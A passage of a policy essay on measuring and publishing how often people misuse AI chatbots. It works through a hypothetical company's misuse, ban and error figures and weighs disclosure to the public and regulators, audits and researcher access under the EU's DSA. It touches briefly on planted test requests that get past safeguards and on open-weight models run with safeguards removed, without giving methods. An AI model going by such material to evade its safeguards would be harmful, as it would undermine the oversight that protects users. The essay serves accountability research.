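| Reports to authorities | 1,000, of which 50% usable | 4,000, of which 30% usable |
| Urgent flags reviewed within four hours | 60% | 85% |

The log of changes has two entries for the second half-year. The company began to count blocked sign-ups from unsupported countries as bans, which added 300,000 bans. It also began to allow unsolicited marketing messages, which it had previously counted as minor misuse.

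A reader should start with the log. Without the blocked sign-ups, bans doubled from 100,000 to 200,000. The increase could still mean more misuse, better detection or more mistakes, and the other rows help to tell these apart.

Serious misuse fell from 0.060% to 0.030% of conversations. The number of conversations grew by half, however, so the totals are

first half-year: 1 billion × 0.060% = 600,000

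second half-year: 1.5 billion × 0.030% = 450,000

The rate halved, but the number of conversations with serious misuse fell by only a quarter, or 150,000. The margin of error on that fall is about 110,000, so the number very probably did fall, but the true fall could be anywhere from 40,000 to 260,000.

That conclusion would be wrong if the reviewers had become worse at recognising misuse. To check this, the company hid known cases in both samples, and reviewers recognised about 90% of them each time. The share of planted cases that got past the safeguards halved, from 40% to 20%, as one would expect if the safeguards improved and people attempted serious misuse as often as before. The company also stopped more offenders within a day and saw fewer of them return. The drop in returning offenders counts as evidence only because the log lists no change in how the company matches returning users.

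The published rate of minor misuse halved, but this is misleading. Under the old rules, the rate would have fallen only from 0.40% to 0.32%. Because the number of conversations grew by half, total cases of minor misuse rose from 4 million to 4.8 million. A press release could truthfully report the halved rate, and readers would need the log to learn that the total had risen.

The sample can't show whether extreme misuse, such as help with a weapon that could kill thousands, rose or fell. Finding no cases in 400,000 conversations is consistent with a rate of up to 7.5 per million, or about 7,500 cases in the first half-year and 11,250 in the second. That upper limit rose because the service grew, so it isn't evidence of greater danger. For such misuse, the company would have to rely on separate planted cases and investigations of suspicious accounts.

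The improvement also came with more mistaken bans and unusable reports. In the first period, 4% of 100,000 bans were wrong, so 4,000 people lost their accounts by mistake. In the second, 10% of 500,000 bans were wrong, which affected 50,000 people. Usable reports to the authorities rose from 500 to 1,200, while unusable ones rose from 500 to 2,800. Police received more good leads but had four times as many reports to sort through.

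The table still can't show that the bans caused the fall in serious misuse. Better refusals may account for most of it, and some offenders may have moved to a rival's chatbot and continued to do harm there.

### Objections to publishing more

Companies that worry about helping attackers could still publish overall catch rates, because a scammer who reads that the safeguards catch 80% of planted cases learns little about how to get past them. A breakdown by language could reveal that the filters hardly work in Maltese, so there is a real reason to keep some details confidential. Security is a weaker reason for keeping everything secret. Wan and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic, which cite security when they withhold other information, both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for it.

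Privacy is a more serious problem, because the samples come from private conversations. Partnership on AI concludes that companies that host their own models can track use without compromising privacy, and Anthropic has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations. Tracking returning users is harder to defend, since the company must keep identifying details of people it has banned. It could store those details in scrambled form and delete them after the 90 days. Some business customers' contracts also forbid the developer to look at their data. A company should state what share of its traffic the sample leaves out, because misuse could move to that traffic and no longer appear in the figures.

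The labour required depends on the size of the sample. Labelling 400,000 conversations at two minutes each would take about 13,000 hours, or roughly 14 full-time reviewers working for six months. Anthropic received about that many appeals in the first half of 2026, so a large developer could manage it. A small developer would struggle, because it would need nearly as large a sample to estimate its misuse rate as precisely. If a start-up labelled 10,000 conversations and found six cases of serious misuse, its true rate could be anything from about 0.02% to 0.13%.

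Small companies therefore need lighter duties, and the Santa Clara Principles already aim their detailed requirements at the largest companies. A log of changes costs almost nothing to keep, and an industry body could run planted cases for many small services at once. But size shouldn't be the only test. A companion app with seven employees may have thousands of teenage users, and its regulator has good reason to ask for more than a log. Bommasani and colleagues add that one standard report could save money for companies that now answer overlapping demands from several governments.

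Products also differ too much for a simple ranking. People will use a coding assistant more for malware and a companion app more for sexual content, and one long conversation may contain as much misuse as 20 short ones. Comparing a company with its own past avoids most of this problem. Planted cases allow a fairer comparison between companies, provided the same testers send the same requests to each service in the same month.

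Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. Their developers can't see what people do with copies on private computers, so they can't estimate how common misuse is or ban anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most people will use such models through a cloud service, because running them takes hardware and skill, and that the service should do the reporting. That works for ordinary users, but determined criminals have the most reason to run a private copy. Partnership on AI also found that guidance on reporting the impact of open models faces serious practical obstacles. Developers can still publish results from planted cases before release, including tests on versions with the safeguards removed, but these results wouldn't show how much misuse happens on private copies.

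Companies may also fear harming their reputation or revealing trade secrets. The first developer to publish an honest prevalence figure will look worse than rivals that publish nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that secrecy will eventually damage a company's reputation more than bad numbers do, but falling participation in the transparency index gives little support for that hope. They accept that governments should step in if companies don't act.

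In the United States, a legal duty to publish could be challenged on free-speech grounds. xAI has sued to block a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* announced a brief arguing that xAI has not shown that the law violates the First Amendment. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the Supreme Court has used several tests for such laws, but each requires the government to show that the duty fits a sufficiently important goal. A short list of figures tied to public safety would probably be easier to defend than a general demand for openness.

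### Who should see the figures and who should check them

The remaining objection is that companies would be assessing their own work. A developer that chooses its own sample, labels it and publishes the result can make mistakes or favour itself at every step. Bommasani and colleagues point out that social networks have rarely given outsiders enough access to check the networks' reports. The DSA already applies three remedies: publication, disclosure to a regulator and access for outsiders.

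Publishing figures lets anyone compare them, and this has already exposed errors. When Trujillo and colleagues compared companies' reports with the EU database, they found very different figures for the share of YouTube's advertising decisions that software had handled. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation, yet marked none of their database entries as fully automated. But the database describes each decision without including the post itself, so outsiders can find contradictions but can't judge whether a removal was right.

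Companies can also change reports after publishing them. Verfassungsblog describes a library of platforms' risk reports, built in case companies quietly amended the originals. The team that built it included members of Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' online documents. A log of changes would need the same protection, because a company could hide other changes by editing the log.

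Confidential disclosure suits details that could help attackers. The DSA lets very large services remove such material from the public versions of their risk and audit reports, but they must give regulators the full text and explain what they removed. For AI developers, the confidential part could include detection rates by language and the wording of planted cases. But the public can't tell whether the regulator understood these figures or acted on them. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour confidential disclosure. Confidential reports to regulators should therefore supplement the public figures.

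An outside audit can test whether the figures are true, but only if the auditor does more than check the company's paperwork. The auditor should draw the random sample, have its own reviewers label part of it and compare their labels with the company's. The company usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing had a similar weakness, and after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States set up a board in 2002 to write standards for auditors of listed companies. A similar body could write standards for sampling and labelling conversations in audits of AI developers.

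Researchers can check a company's work without being paid by it. Article 40 of the DSA allows approved researchers to request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study the risks these services create in the EU and how well the companies' measures work. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A company can ask the regulator to change a request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must propose another way to give the researchers what they need.

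This comes close to the ideal arrangement, because the data stay confidential while the findings become public. But researchers couldn't use this route until 29 October 2025, more than two years after the first platforms came under the strictest duties. It also produces one-off studies on subjects researchers choose, so it can't replace a regular audit, and it doesn't cover small services.

ChatGPT comes under Article 40 in January 2027, when its other new duties also begin. It is not yet settled whether the designation covers ordinary chats or only web searches, and this will determine which data researchers can request. If chats are included, researchers with access to a random sample could make the first outside estimate of how often ChatGPT gives people real help with misuse.
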